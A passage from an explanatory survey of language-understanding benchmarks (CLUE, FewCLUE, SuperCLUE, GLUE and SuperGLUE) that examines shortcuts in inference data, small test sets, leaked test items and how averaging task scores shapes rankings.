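| mT5-XXL | 13 billion | 49.4 | 152 | 183 |
| CPM-2 | 11 billion | 51.2 | 157 | 194 |

The published index only rescales the flat average, so the two always rank models in the same order. Nearly three quarters of CPM-2's lead over the baseline comes from two tasks, reading comprehension and mathematics.

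The rule as written would have had its own bias, because dividing by a baseline's score gives the most influence to the tasks on which the baseline did worst. The baseline scored 87.7 on matching classical poems to modern descriptions, so no model can get more than 114 on that task, while a perfect model would get 543 on mathematics.

The scores by ability are more useful than the total, which does not show how much a model's lead varies from one ability to another. CPM-2 beat the slightly larger mT5-XXL on most abilities, which Yao and colleagues attributed to better pre-training. Compared with the smallest model, CPM-2 was only 8% better at summarising text but almost three times as good at translation.

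### FewCLUE

In *FewCLUE* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), CLUE's organisers kept the unweighted average but removed most of the training data. They wanted to test how well models learn a Chinese task from a handful of labelled examples, as GPT-3 had done in English.

FewCLUE has nine tasks, six of them from CLUE. The three new tasks are to judge product reviews, sort scientific abstracts into 67 disciplines, and decide whether two remarks to Oppo's voice assistant mean the same thing. Tasks with two or three labels get 32 training examples in total. Tasks with more labels get 8 or 16 per label, and the idiom task gets 42 in total. The whole suite has about 1,900 training examples, while CLUE's idiom task alone had 577,000. Each task also comes with up to 20,000 unlabelled examples, and with several alternative training sets because results from one tiny sample can be due to chance.

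The paper compares ordinary fine-tuning with methods designed for small samples. The main ones work as follows:

- PET turns the task into filling a gap, which is what a BERT-type model learned to do in pre-training. "This is a nice phone case" becomes "This is a nice phone case. I think it's ___ good", and the model chooses between "very" and "not".
- P-tuning does the same, but learns a string of vectors in place of the hand-written words around the gap.
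- EFL turns every task into natural language inference. It first trains the model on MNLI, GLUE's large inference set, in machine translation.

| Method | Chinese RoBERTa | Baidu's ERNIE 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.1 | 48.3 |
| PET | 57.4 | 56.4 |
| P-tuning | 59.9 | 54.4 |
| EFL | 55.9 | 52.3 |

People scored 82.5, and a baseline that always gave the most common answer scored 29.0. The best method scored about 23 points below people, more than twice the gap in the CLUE paper.

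ERNIE was the better model under ordinary fine-tuning, and RoBERTa was better under all three of the other methods. Which pre-trained model "wins" therefore depends on how researchers adapt it. (The abstract of the paper pairs the best methods with the wrong models; the table of results has them right.)

Fine-tuning on so few examples was hardly better than no fine-tuning, as RoBERTa scored 44.6 without it. On the idiom task, fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 14.9, about what guessing among seven idioms would give, while the model without fine-tuning scored 57.6 by filling the gap directly. Pre-training had given the model knowledge needed for this task, but the fine-tuned model failed to use it.

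EFL scored 66.2 on the inference task, OCNLI, where every other method scored below 50. But its model had already trained on several hundred thousand translated inference pairs, so the score reflects training on labels from a related task more than learning from 32 examples. On the Winograd task, no method scored above 59, compared with 98 for people and 50 for guessing.

The results were also unstable. Fine-tuned RoBERTa's Winograd score varied by about 14 points around its average. The model that did best on the validation data often did not do best on the test data, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little on this suite.

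### SuperCLUE

After ChatGPT came out, a test on which teams fine-tune a model for each task no longer matched how people used the technology. In 2023 the CLUE organisation and Westlake University introduced SuperCLUE, which tests models as they are, without training or solved examples. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SuperCLUE*, describe three parts:

- User votes. On a website named after a Chinese television series, a user sends a request to two anonymous models and picks the better answer. The paper uses 9,900 votes.
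- Open questions. There are 300 in ten categories, such as role play, calculation and safety, and each has a follow-up question that tests whether the model can carry on a conversation.
- Closed questions. GPT-3.5 rewrote the 300 first questions as multiple choice with four options, and people checked and corrected them. One asks which writer coined a well-known proverb about a drunkard who is not really interested in the wine.

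Closed questions have a right answer, so the score is accuracy. Open answers have no label to compare with, and for these GPT-4 acts as the judge. It reads the question, the model's answer and ChatGPT's answer, and says which is better or declares a tie. The score is

win-and-tie rate = (wins + ties) / comparisons

The score from user votes uses the same formula and compares each model with the others on the site. A tie counts for both sides, so every model there scored well above 50.

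| Model | Closed | Open, first question | Open, follow-up | User votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.7 | 94.5 | 94.9 | |
| Claude Instant | 64.3 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 86.0 |
| MiniMax | 60.7 | 65.3 | 47.3 | 86.7 |
| Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan | 56.7 | 57.1 | 41.7 | |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 57.7 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 85.6 |
| Ziya-13B | 56.7 | 29.1 | 14.1 | 72.5 |
| RWKV-world-7B | 19.7 | 17.2 | 6.6 | 80.2 |

Wenxin Yiyan and Ziya got the same score on the closed questions, but Wenxin Yiyan's win-and-tie rate on the open ones was about twice as high. Seven of the eight Chinese models were within five points of each other on the closed questions but spread over 36 points on the open ones. Across all eight, the correlation between closed and open scores was 0.55, which Xu and colleagues call not significant. With only eight models, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be significant, so there are too few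 models to show that the two formats measure different things. The difference in spread is better evidence that closed questions separate models poorly.

The 2023 paper reports the parts separately and has no single total like CLUE's. It also reports that a mixture of 49% closed questions and 51% follow-up questions best predicts user votes, with a correlation of 0.94. That figure is based on only five models, all Chinese. The table also includes user votes for Claude Instant and RWKV. With all seven models, the same mixture correlates at only about 0.6, mainly because users liked RWKV far more than its test scores would suggest. The weights are therefore not a sound basis for a formula that combines the parts into one score.

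GPT-4's verdicts agreed fairly well with people's, with a correlation of 0.80 between the win rates each assigned. GPT-4 therefore ranks models much as people do, but it can still be wrong about a particular answer. In the paper's example, a riddle asks how you can throw a ball as hard as you can and have it come back, though it touches nothing and nobody throws it back. The usual solution is to throw it straight up. GPT-4 noted that one answer mentioned gravity, but preferred the other, which explained how to put spin on the ball.

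The judge, GPT-4, was also one of the ranked models. It compared its own answers with ChatGPT's and gave itself 94.6 across all the open questions. The score may well have been fair, since GPT-4 also led on the closed questions, but using a judge from one of the ranked companies is an obvious weakness in a test that compares American and Chinese models.

The CLUE organisation, which runs SuperCLUE, has long used data from companies that compete in its rankings, which raises a question about its independence. Ant Financial, an affiliate of Alibaba, supplied CLUE's customer-service questions, and Oppo supplied the voice-assistant task in FewCLUE. The SuperCLUE paper also ends with a plan to provide evaluation services. None of this shows favourable treatment, but if the ranked companies pay for such services, readers of the ranking should know.

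aifireme's *2026 AI Large Language Model Providers* (2026), a blog post and second-hand source, lists four models in SuperCLUE's top group for May 2026: two versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It describes the leading Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, as close behind. In 2023, the best Chinese model won or tied 58% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, while GPT-4 won or tied 95%.

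### Suites for other languages

Groups in other countries also copied GLUE. Dong and colleagues mention the French FLUE of 2019 and the Indonesian IndoNLU of 2020, and Russian SuperGLUE and the Korean KLUE followed the same pattern of several tasks and one leaderboard. Other suites covered many languages at once. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Google and DeepMind released XTREME in March 2020, with nine tasks covering 40 languages from 12 families. Microsoft's XGLUE followed two months later with 11 tasks in 19 languages, and some of the tasks require a system to write text. XGLUE's training data are all in English, so a score in another language measures how much of what a model learned from English examples carries over.

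## Weaknesses in the test data: shortcuts, small samples and leaked answers

A task score in these suites is the share of test items on which a system's answer matches the official label, or a related figure such as F1. It can mislead readers who take it as a measure of an ability, such as drawing inferences or working out what a pronoun refers to. A system may find the labels by an easier route, its rank may depend on luck with a few items, or its training text may have contained the test. Wrong labels, which Declerck and colleagues found in SuperGLUE, also distort scores.

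### Shortcuts in the inference tasks

In MNLI, GLUE's largest NLI task, paid workers were given a sentence (the premise) and a label, and wrote a second sentence (the hypothesis) to fit them. In 2018, two groups, led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak, trained classifiers that received only the hypothesis. The classifiers did well above chance, even though the correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Negation and other function words were strong signs of a contradiction.

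*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) repeated the experiment with a simple classifier that uses only single words and adjacent word pairs from the hypothesis. It labelled 54.3% of MNLI's development pairs correctly, against 33% for guessing. On RTE, the small NLI task in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, it got 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing between two labels. RTE either lacks such cues or has too few training examples for this classifier to learn them.

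A strong model need not rely on a cue just because a weak classifier can. To find out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the test items. In an invented example, "A man is selling fruit" and "The man is not selling fruit" become "A is selling" and "The is not selling". A reader can no longer tell who is selling what, but "not" still points to a contradiction. They then calculated how much of a system's lead over guessing survived:

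R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (intact score − chance)

A small RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI labelled 87.8% of the intact pairs correctly and about 73% with all nouns removed, so it kept 72% of its lead over guessing. The table compares it with newer models on MNLI, RTE and Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a 2020 data set whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models.

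| System | MNLI, intact | Lead kept | RTE, intact | Lead kept | ANLI, intact | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (larger version for ANLI) | 87.8 | 72% | 70.8 | 19% | 56.1 | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70% | 90.6 | 30% | 61.6 | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63% | 91.3 | 40% | 75.2 | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56% | 80.1 | 48% | 71.4 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49% | 88.5 | 37% | 57.7 | 25% |
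| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43% | 88.8 | 34% | 77.9 | 38% |

Every system in the table keeps more of its lead on MNLI than on ANLI. The difference is small only for Grok 4.7, the one model that reasons before it answers, and its figures are based on 400 items per task.

MNLI has been public for years, so the newer models might have memorised it and recognised the pairs even without the nouns. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 pairs that no model could have seen, using Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models from outside the comparison wrote most of the hypotheses, some following MNLI's instructions and others avoiding the best-known cues. Without nouns, all eight language models kept more of their lead on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the pairs that avoided those cues (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not" and the other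 function words, all seven models tested kept more of their lead on the pairs that avoided the cues.

Memorisation cannot explain a pattern that appears on new sentences, so the cues must explain it. However, the sample is small, and one volunteer checked most of the items. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, which may account for part of the difference.

The models labelled 93–98% of the intact cue-free pairs correctly, so they could draw inferences when they had to. An MNLI score cannot establish this ability, because a system that exploits the cues can get the same score as one that understands the sentences.

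Word overlap is another shortcut. "The judge thanked the senator" and "The senator thanked the judge" use the same words, but the second does not follow from the first. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that NLI models relied heavily on overlap, and systems at the top of the leaderboards failed on simple pairs like this.

*WinoWhat*, a 2025 study of reworded pronoun puzzles, reports that some of the original Winograd schemas can be solved using word statistics, although they were designed to prevent this.

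In an invented example, "The lion chased the zebra because it was hungry", working out what "it" refers to is easy for a system trained on text where "hungry" often appears near "lion". According to *WinoWhat* (2025), models also did worse when researchers changed the tense or gender in a schema or replaced a word with a synonym.

Scores on some GLUE tasks depend more on language structure than scores on others. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis altered the tasks' sentences, CoLA scores fell most, because word order and word endings decide whether a sentence is grammatical. Models kept most of their performance on the sentiment task SST-2, because a film review with its words out of order usually still contains words like "dull" or "charming".

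### Reworded test items

A system that understands a sentence should give the same answer to a faithful paraphrase. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, tested 17 chat models on four GLUE tasks: MNLI, QNLI, SST-2 and the Quora question pairs. They made three new versions of each test. The first paraphrased the items, the second made small changes such as substituting synonyms or switching from active to passive, and the third used a language model to write variants intended to confuse a classifier without changing the label. They divided the average accuracy on the three versions by the accuracy on the original items.

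When Anthropic's Claude gave its single most probable answer, its average scores on the rewritten items were 0.79 to 0.82 times its scores on the original ones. At a ratio of 0.80, a model that scores 90 on the original items averages 72 on the rewritten ones. When Joshi and colleagues sampled ten answers and took the majority, Claude's ratios rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

These figures should be treated with caution. A rewrite that accidentally changes the meaning counts as an error by the model, and the paper allows an automatic filter instead of human checks. The list of models gives no version for Claude and includes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 3, a size Meta never released. The gain from voting is also suspiciously large, because when a model answers with one letter, its most probable letter should nearly always match the majority of ten draws. The drop under rewording fits the other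 evidence, but its size is uncertain.

### Small test sets

DeBERTa's ensemble answered 140 of the 146 test items in WSC, SuperGLUE's Winograd task, correctly, which is 95.9%. Treat those items as a random sample of all the pronoun problems the organisers could have used. The standard error is then

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.959 × 0.041 / 146) ≈ 1.6 points

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, about 3.2 points either way. WSC is one of eight tasks, so this uncertainty is worth 0.4 points on the aggregate score. DeBERTa's lead over people was 0.5.

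The same calculation works for the other SuperGLUE tasks that use plain accuracy.

| Task | Test items | DeBERTa, ensemble | 95% margin | Effect on the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3,245 | 90.4 | ±1.0 | ±0.13 |
| COPA | 500 | 98.4 | ±1.1 | ±0.14 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 93.2 | ±0.9 | ±0.11 |
| WiC | 1,400 | 77.5 | ±2.2 | ±0.27 |
| WSC | 146 | 95.9 | ±3.2 | ±0.40 |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives ±0.53 for these five tasks together. The other three tasks can only widen the margin. The human score is even less certain. People answered 100 BoolQ questions, a sample with a margin of about six points, which alone gives the aggregate a margin of nearly 0.8.

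Two systems that take the same test share some of the chance variation in their scores, so comparing them item by item is more precise. Suppose a new system corrects k of an older system's errors and makes no new ones. If the two were equally good, the chance that all k changes would go in one direction is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. That is 6.3% for five changes and 3.1% for six, so the difference must be at least six answers to pass the usual 5% threshold. On WSC, six answers are 4.1 points. DeBERTa made only six errors there, so a later system needed a perfect score to beat it by this standard. Vega v2, the leader in October 2022, got four more answers right than DeBERTa.

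*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects a real difference, across language-processing research. It found that the test sets of several GLUE tasks were so small that most attempted comparisons with the best existing models lacked adequate power. Low power makes real improvements easy to miss. It also exaggerates those that are detected, because on a small test a modest improvement looks significant only when luck has inflated it.

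Scores also vary because of chance in training. Fine-tuning starts from some random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs of the same recipe give different models. Liu, Huang and colleagues saw this in their 60 runs per method on the Winograd task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found another case on RTE, where an earlier study by Talman's group had reported an accuracy of 47.3% for a RoBERTa trained on sentences without nouns. Entailments make up 47.3% of RTE's development items, which suggests that the original model had given the same answer every time. Three new runs averaged 62.9%.

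Chat models avoid the randomness of fine-tuning, but their scores can still vary between runs. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs of one evaluation, even when the model was set to always pick the most probable word. Small rounding differences on the server can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

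### Test items in web text

Pre-training text comes mostly from the web, and so do many test sets. Test items get into a training corpus either because the organisers took them from web pages or because somebody later uploaded the data set. Finding an item's text in a corpus is much less serious than finding the text with its label.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched C4, the web pages on which Google pre-trained T5, for exact copies of GLUE test sentences, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The share found in C4 ranged from 1.8% for QNLI's questions to 53.6% for its sentences. Those sentences come from Wikipedia, so their presence shows little more than that C4 includes Wikipedia text. The search found no labelled copies that had entered C4 through uploaded data sets.

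A stricter search counts a test item as found only if all its parts, such as the premise and hypothesis, appear in the same document. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) applied this search to four corpora. The table gives the percentage of test items found.

| Task | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| STS-B | 3.5 | 3.1 | 11.1 | 9.9 |
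| RTE | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67.5 |
| WNLI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| COPA | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 100 |
| WiC | 64.4 | 49.4 | 18.6 | 60.2 |
| CB | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| MultiRC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReCoRD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original Winograd schemas | 29.3 | 30.4 | 32.2 | 58.2 |

Three of the corpora contain almost none of COPA and RTE, while the fourth contains most or all of both, which suggests that someone had uploaded copies of them. *Dolma* (2024), which describes another large training corpus, traces many such cases to GitHub, where public code repositories often contain copies of data sets. It also reports that the Dolma corpus contains over 90% of WiC's test set.

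WiC's test items probably leaked in a different way. They are short phrases from dictionaries, and a web page that lists examples of a word will often contain both phrases of an item. The page could even show whether both phrases use the word in the same sense. SuperGLUE therefore forbids entrants to train on WiC's dictionary data, but a team that pre-trains on web text may do so without knowing. The leak seems to have helped little, since T5 scored 3.1 points below people even though its training text contained 64% of the WiC test items.

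The Winograd figures cover the 273 original schemas, from which SuperGLUE built its training and development sets. SuperGLUE's test items come from fiction books, and the web has fewer copies of such text. RedPajama, for example, contains only three of WNLI's 146 test items.

The number of leaked items found depends on the counting method as well as the corpus. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google model, counted an item as leaked if it shared a long enough run of words with the training text. It flagged 157 of the 273 Winograd schemas but only 46 of the 638 WiC validation items, possibly because WiC's phrases are too short to contain such a run.

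Newer measurements found fairly little leakage of MNLI into training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training text of the OLMo models and found 21% of MNLI's premises, but only 1–4% of the longer hypotheses in MNLI and ANLI. *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?* (2025) estimated leakage indirectly, by comparing a model before and after a little training on each benchmark, and its estimate for MNLI was among the lowest.

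Overlap with training data looks worse for SQuAD, the source of QNLI. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found 40.1% of a sample of SQuAD's passages in one large training corpus, 2.8% in the Pile, and 2.7% and 33.0% in two web crawls from early 2025. They counted a passage as present if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared in a corpus. Since the passages are Wikipedia text, these figures may partly reflect how much of Wikipedia each crawl included.

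### Labels in the tuning data

Private test labels protect GLUE and SuperGLUE only when researchers use the test sets. Many evaluations of large language models use the development sets instead, because their labels are public, so researchers can compute scores themselves. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the development sets for all nine GLUE tasks except WNLI.

Those public labels can enter a model through instruction tuning, in which developers train it on thousands or millions of labelled examples rewritten as requests and answers. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, a 2026 paper on choosing such examples, uses a pool of about 6.1 million training and validation examples from 309 tasks.

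The data pool in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) appears to draw on GLUE and SuperGLUE. If so, a model tuned on it may have learned the answers to the development items, and its later score on those items would partly measure recall.

Contamination has been a concern with instruction-tuned models since they first appeared. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the developers of FLAN, an early Google model of this kind, found at least half of the examples contaminated in 7 of their 26 evaluation data sets.

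### How much leaked items raise scores

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared MNLI and ANLI pairs whose premises they had found in OLMo's training text with the remaining pairs. If models had memorised the pairs, removing words should lower accuracy less on the first group. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. The search covered only word-for-word copies of premises, so it can't rule out every form of memorisation.

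*DataComp-LM* (2024) similarly found that another model's scores on most benchmarks hardly changed when the evaluation left out items that appeared in the training text.

*Hubble* (2025) deliberately put test items into the training text. Some came from WinoGrande, whose puzzles are pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Training on one sentence of a pair did not help the models with the other. Memorising test items therefore raises the score on those items without improving the ability being tested, and a test that includes both sentences of each pair can reveal this.

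Some of the worst recent cases of leaked answers appear in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which gave four public Chinese models a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then reproduced other test questions in order, with their answers and a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96% of the problems in a well-known programming test and 85% of the questions in a science test.

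The study then marked every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE would have solved some of the items without seeing them first. None of the 20 benchmarks is a GLUE or SuperGLUE task. The closest is WinoGrande, where all four models appeared to reproduce 13–14% of the items. However, WinoGrande's sentences come in nearly identical pairs, which can produce such matches without any leak.

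Researchers have shown that many GLUE and SuperGLUE inputs are on the web, but have not shown that this has raised scores much. The risk of inflated scores is greatest for COPA and RTE in models trained on corpora such as RedPajama. Nobody outside the companies that train closed models can run the same searches on those models' training text.

### Bowman and Dahl's criteria

Samuel Bowman, a co-creator of GLUE and SuperGLUE, drew up a list of requirements with George Dahl of Google. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a sound benchmark should meet four criteria:

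1. Validity: a system that scores much higher should really be better at the task. The data must cover the full range of language in its domain and contain so few shortcuts that a system can't reach near-human scores through them.
2. Reliable annotation: the labels should be correct and unambiguous.
3. Statistical power: the test should be large and hard enough to detect any difference between systems that matters.
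4. Disincentives for bias: the benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward systems for having them.

They knew of no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task that met all four.

They see promise in improving validity by having experts add test items to fill gaps or supervise the crowdworkers. They cite OCNLI, the inference task in CLUE, as an example, although its bonuses for writing varied sentences did not remove the shortcuts.

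Careful checking can remove careless labels, but some disagreements between annotators are legitimate. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich", on which sensible people differ. They cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of the examples across several inference data sets. Annotators also disagreed on RTE, which GLUE compiled from four competitions. Nangia and Bowman report that agreement in those competitions ranged from 80% to 97%.

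Ambiguous items also favour machines, because fine-tuning teaches a model which answer the annotators usually chose, as with the Quora question pairs in GLUE. Bowman and Dahl suggest removing such items, accepting several answers, or asking systems to predict how annotators' votes split.

The third criterion requires more test data as systems improve. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, and a test of a few thousand items can detect it. A rise from 98% to 98.1% also removes one error in twenty, but Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting it takes about a hundred times as much data. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives a factor of about twelve, because results vary less when errors are rare. The factor approaches a hundred only if the two systems disagree as often at 98% accuracy as at 80%.

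WSC has only 146 test items, but a much larger test would be expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that labeling 500,000 inference items, with ten labels each, would cost about 940,000 dollars at 45 seconds a label and 15 dollars an hour. Writing the items would bring the total above a million dollars.

SuperGLUE already included Winogender, a test of gender bias, in an attempt to meet the fourth criterion. Entrants have to submit Winogender predictions to see their other scores, but Bowman and Dahl found that a large majority of papers reporting SuperGLUE results, including those on T5 and DeBERTa, left out the Winogender score. They consider having the website show only a combined score, so that nobody could publish the main score without the bias score.

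### The dispute over adversarial test sets

By 2021 many researchers wanted to replace fixed test sets with adversarial ones, made by keeping only items that an existing model gets wrong or by asking people to write items that fool it. The Dynabench project argued that ordinary benchmarks saturate, contain artefacts and encourage researchers to overfit, and that people should keep writing new items to fool the latest models.

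Bowman and Dahl accept this diagnosis but reject the proposed solution of building tests from a model's errors. Such a test guarantees that model a low score without making the test valid. It can leave out whole areas of language that the model already handles, even though any competent system needs them. It also rewards systems for differing from that model.

In an invented example, reference model A gets 200 of 1,000 items wrong, and those 200 become the test. System B also gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong, but only 100 of those are items that A got wrong too. System C gets only 150 wrong, 130 of which A also got wrong.

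| System | Accuracy on all 1,000 items | Accuracy on A's 200 errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 85% | 35% |

C is the best system, but B scores highest on the test. A team could exploit this by pre-training its model on different text from the reference model, so that the two models make errors on different examples. CLUE's organisers took a similar risk when they used a small model to filter the data for two tasks.

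The results of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis are the best evidence for asking people to write examples that fool a model, as ANLI did. Their simple classifier, which saw only hypotheses, scored 42–43% on ANLI against 54% on MNLI, so this method did remove some of the cues annotators leave. Systems also lost far more of their lead on ANLI when the nouns were removed. In 2026, seven years after RoBERTa appeared, the language models' scores on ANLI still differed by more than 25 points.

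The same study supports Bowman and Dahl on another point. The cue-free pairs were new items that nobody had filtered against a model, and they tested inference without the main shortcuts. But all eight language models scored between 93% and 98%, and a test of only 148 pairs is too small to rank models that close together. A fixed test set can be fair to current models, but it would have to be much harder or larger to tell them apart.

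Bowman and Dahl suggest combining frequent testing on a conventional benchmark with occasional competitions in which people try to fool every system and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool. In these competitions, the errors that count do not depend on a single reference model.

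## What an average over tasks hides

Even if every label in a suite were correct, no answers had leaked and the data contained no shortcuts, the organisers would still have to turn eight or nine task scores into one number. GLUE, SuperGLUE and CLUE all use an unweighted mean, and in a close contest that choice can decide which model ranks first. Most of the scores below date from 2019 to 2022, and today's models are far stronger, but the arithmetic applies to any ranking built this way.

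### What one answer is worth

GLUE's formula for nine tasks becomes (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T for a suite of T tasks with scores s₁ to s_T. If a task uses accuracy on n test items, each right answer adds 100/n to the task score, and so adds

100 / (T · n)

to the aggregate. Tasks count equally, which means that answers do not. The table shows six of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The other two, CB and MultiRC, use F1 scores over several answers, so a single answer there has no fixed value.

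| Task | Test items | Share of all SuperGLUE test items | Share of the aggregate | One right answer adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | 146 | 0.7% | 12.5% | 0.086 |
| COPA | 500 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 0.025 |
| WiC | 1,400 | 6.9% | 12.5% | 0.0089 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 14.7% | 12.5% | 0.0042 |
| BoolQ | 3,245 | 16.0% | 12.5% | 0.0039 |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 49.2% | 12.5% | 0.00125 |

One answer about a pronoun in WSC affects the SuperGLUE score about 68 times as much as one answer about a missing name in ReCoRD. In CLUE, one answer about a pronoun counts about 79 times as much as one about an idiom.

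Weighting each task by its number of test items would not solve the problem. DeBERTa's lead over people in January 2021 would grow from 0.5 points to 2.1 (90.9 to 88.8), because ReCoRD, a task DeBERTa was good at, would make up half the total. The weights would depend on how many news articles someone happened to collect.

The formula also adds up numbers with different units. Take a yes-or-no task with equally common answers, and a system that gets the same share a of the "yes" and the "no" items right. Its accuracy is a, and its Matthews correlation is 2a − 1. A rise from 80% to 90% right therefore adds 10 points on a task that uses accuracy and 20 on one that uses Matthews correlation. Progress on CoLA, the grammar task, counts roughly twice as much as the same progress on RTE, although nobody decided that grammar should matter more. (CoLA's classes are uneven, which changes the factor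 a little.)

### Choosing the tasks

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested how much a SuperGLUE ranking depends on which tasks are in the suite. They took the task scores of about 55 models, mostly variants of the Transformer with changed components, and recomputed the average for every possible selection of the eight tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six models came first at least once. Among the top three or the top five, nearly 60 of the 70 selections gave different orders.

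Many of these models are closely related, so small and partly accidental differences decide their order. The experiment shows that a ranking of similar models is fragile, but it is weaker evidence about models that differ widely. Even so, when a researcher reports only the winner on one fixed set of tasks, readers cannot tell whether the models were similar or very different.

The same test can be applied to the best-known comparison on SuperGLUE, between people and the DeBERTa ensemble. Going by their published task scores, people beat DeBERTa on 28 of the 70 possible selections of four tasks and lose on 42. DeBERTa wins all 35 selections that include MultiRC, the reading task with several true answers per question, because its 9.1-point lead there is larger than people's three largest leads combined. People win 28 of the 35 selections without MultiRC.

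Averaging over tasks also gives some abilities more weight than others. Four of GLUE's nine tasks are forms of natural language inference and three concern similarity or paraphrase, so these two kinds of judgement account for seven ninths of the score. Dehghani and colleagues point out that such tasks all require matching two texts, which favours models like BERT that compare every word of one text with every word of the other. They argue that a different but equally sensible choice of tasks might have encouraged other architectures, such as pre-trained convolutional networks. The advantage on GLUE does not always carry over to practice, because comparing texts word by word often takes too much computation for a system that must search millions of documents.

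The choice mattered because so many researchers relied on GLUE. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pre-trained language models, and all of them reported GLUE scores. A reviewer could reject a method for lacking a GLUE result, whether or not GLUE suited it.

### Other kinds of mean

In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Tatiana Shavrina and Valentin Malykh keep the tasks and change the arithmetic. Besides the usual arithmetic mean they use two others:

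- geometric mean = (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_T)^(1/T)
- harmonic mean = T / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s_T)

The geometric and harmonic means give low scores more weight than the arithmetic mean does. For scores of 50 and 100, the arithmetic mean is 75, the geometric mean 70.7 and the harmonic mean 66.7. Shavrina and Malykh report that with either the geometric or the harmonic mean, humans return to first place on SuperGLUE, and conclude that no system had yet reached the human level there.

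Their own table of scores does not support this explanation. The new means cover ten scores, because they include SuperGLUE's two diagnostic sets, while the official score covers only the eight tasks. Separating the two changes gives this:

| Scores included | Kind of mean | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks | Arithmetic (official) | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Eight tasks | Geometric | 89.1 | 89.9 |
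| Eight tasks | Harmonic | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Eight tasks and two diagnostic sets | Arithmetic | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| Eight tasks and two diagnostic sets | Geometric | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| Eight tasks and two diagnostic sets | Harmonic | 88.0 | 86.9 |

On the eight tasks, DeBERTa leads under all three means. Its lead is larger under the two alternatives to the arithmetic mean because they penalise low scores, and the lowest score on either side is the human 66.9 on MultiRC. With the diagnostic sets included, people lead even under the arithmetic mean. They scored 76.6 on the broad diagnostic set against DeBERTa's 66.7, and 99.5 against 93.6 on Winogender. There may be good reasons to count these sets, but the change in leader comes from the choice of tasks, not the kind of mean.

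The GLUE table in the same paper has a worse fault, which moves people from sixteenth place to first. Its geometric mean for people, 86.9, matches their ten task scores (MNLI counts as two). Its mean for DeBERTa, 86.3, matches only if there is an eleventh score of about 53, which must be from GLUE's diagnostic set. The systems' averages therefore include a hard test that the human average leaves out. On the ten task scores alone, DeBERTa averages about 90.5 and people 86.9. If the human average had included the 80 that GLUE's six experts scored on the diagnostic set, people and DeBERTa would have tied at 86.3.

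### Voting rules

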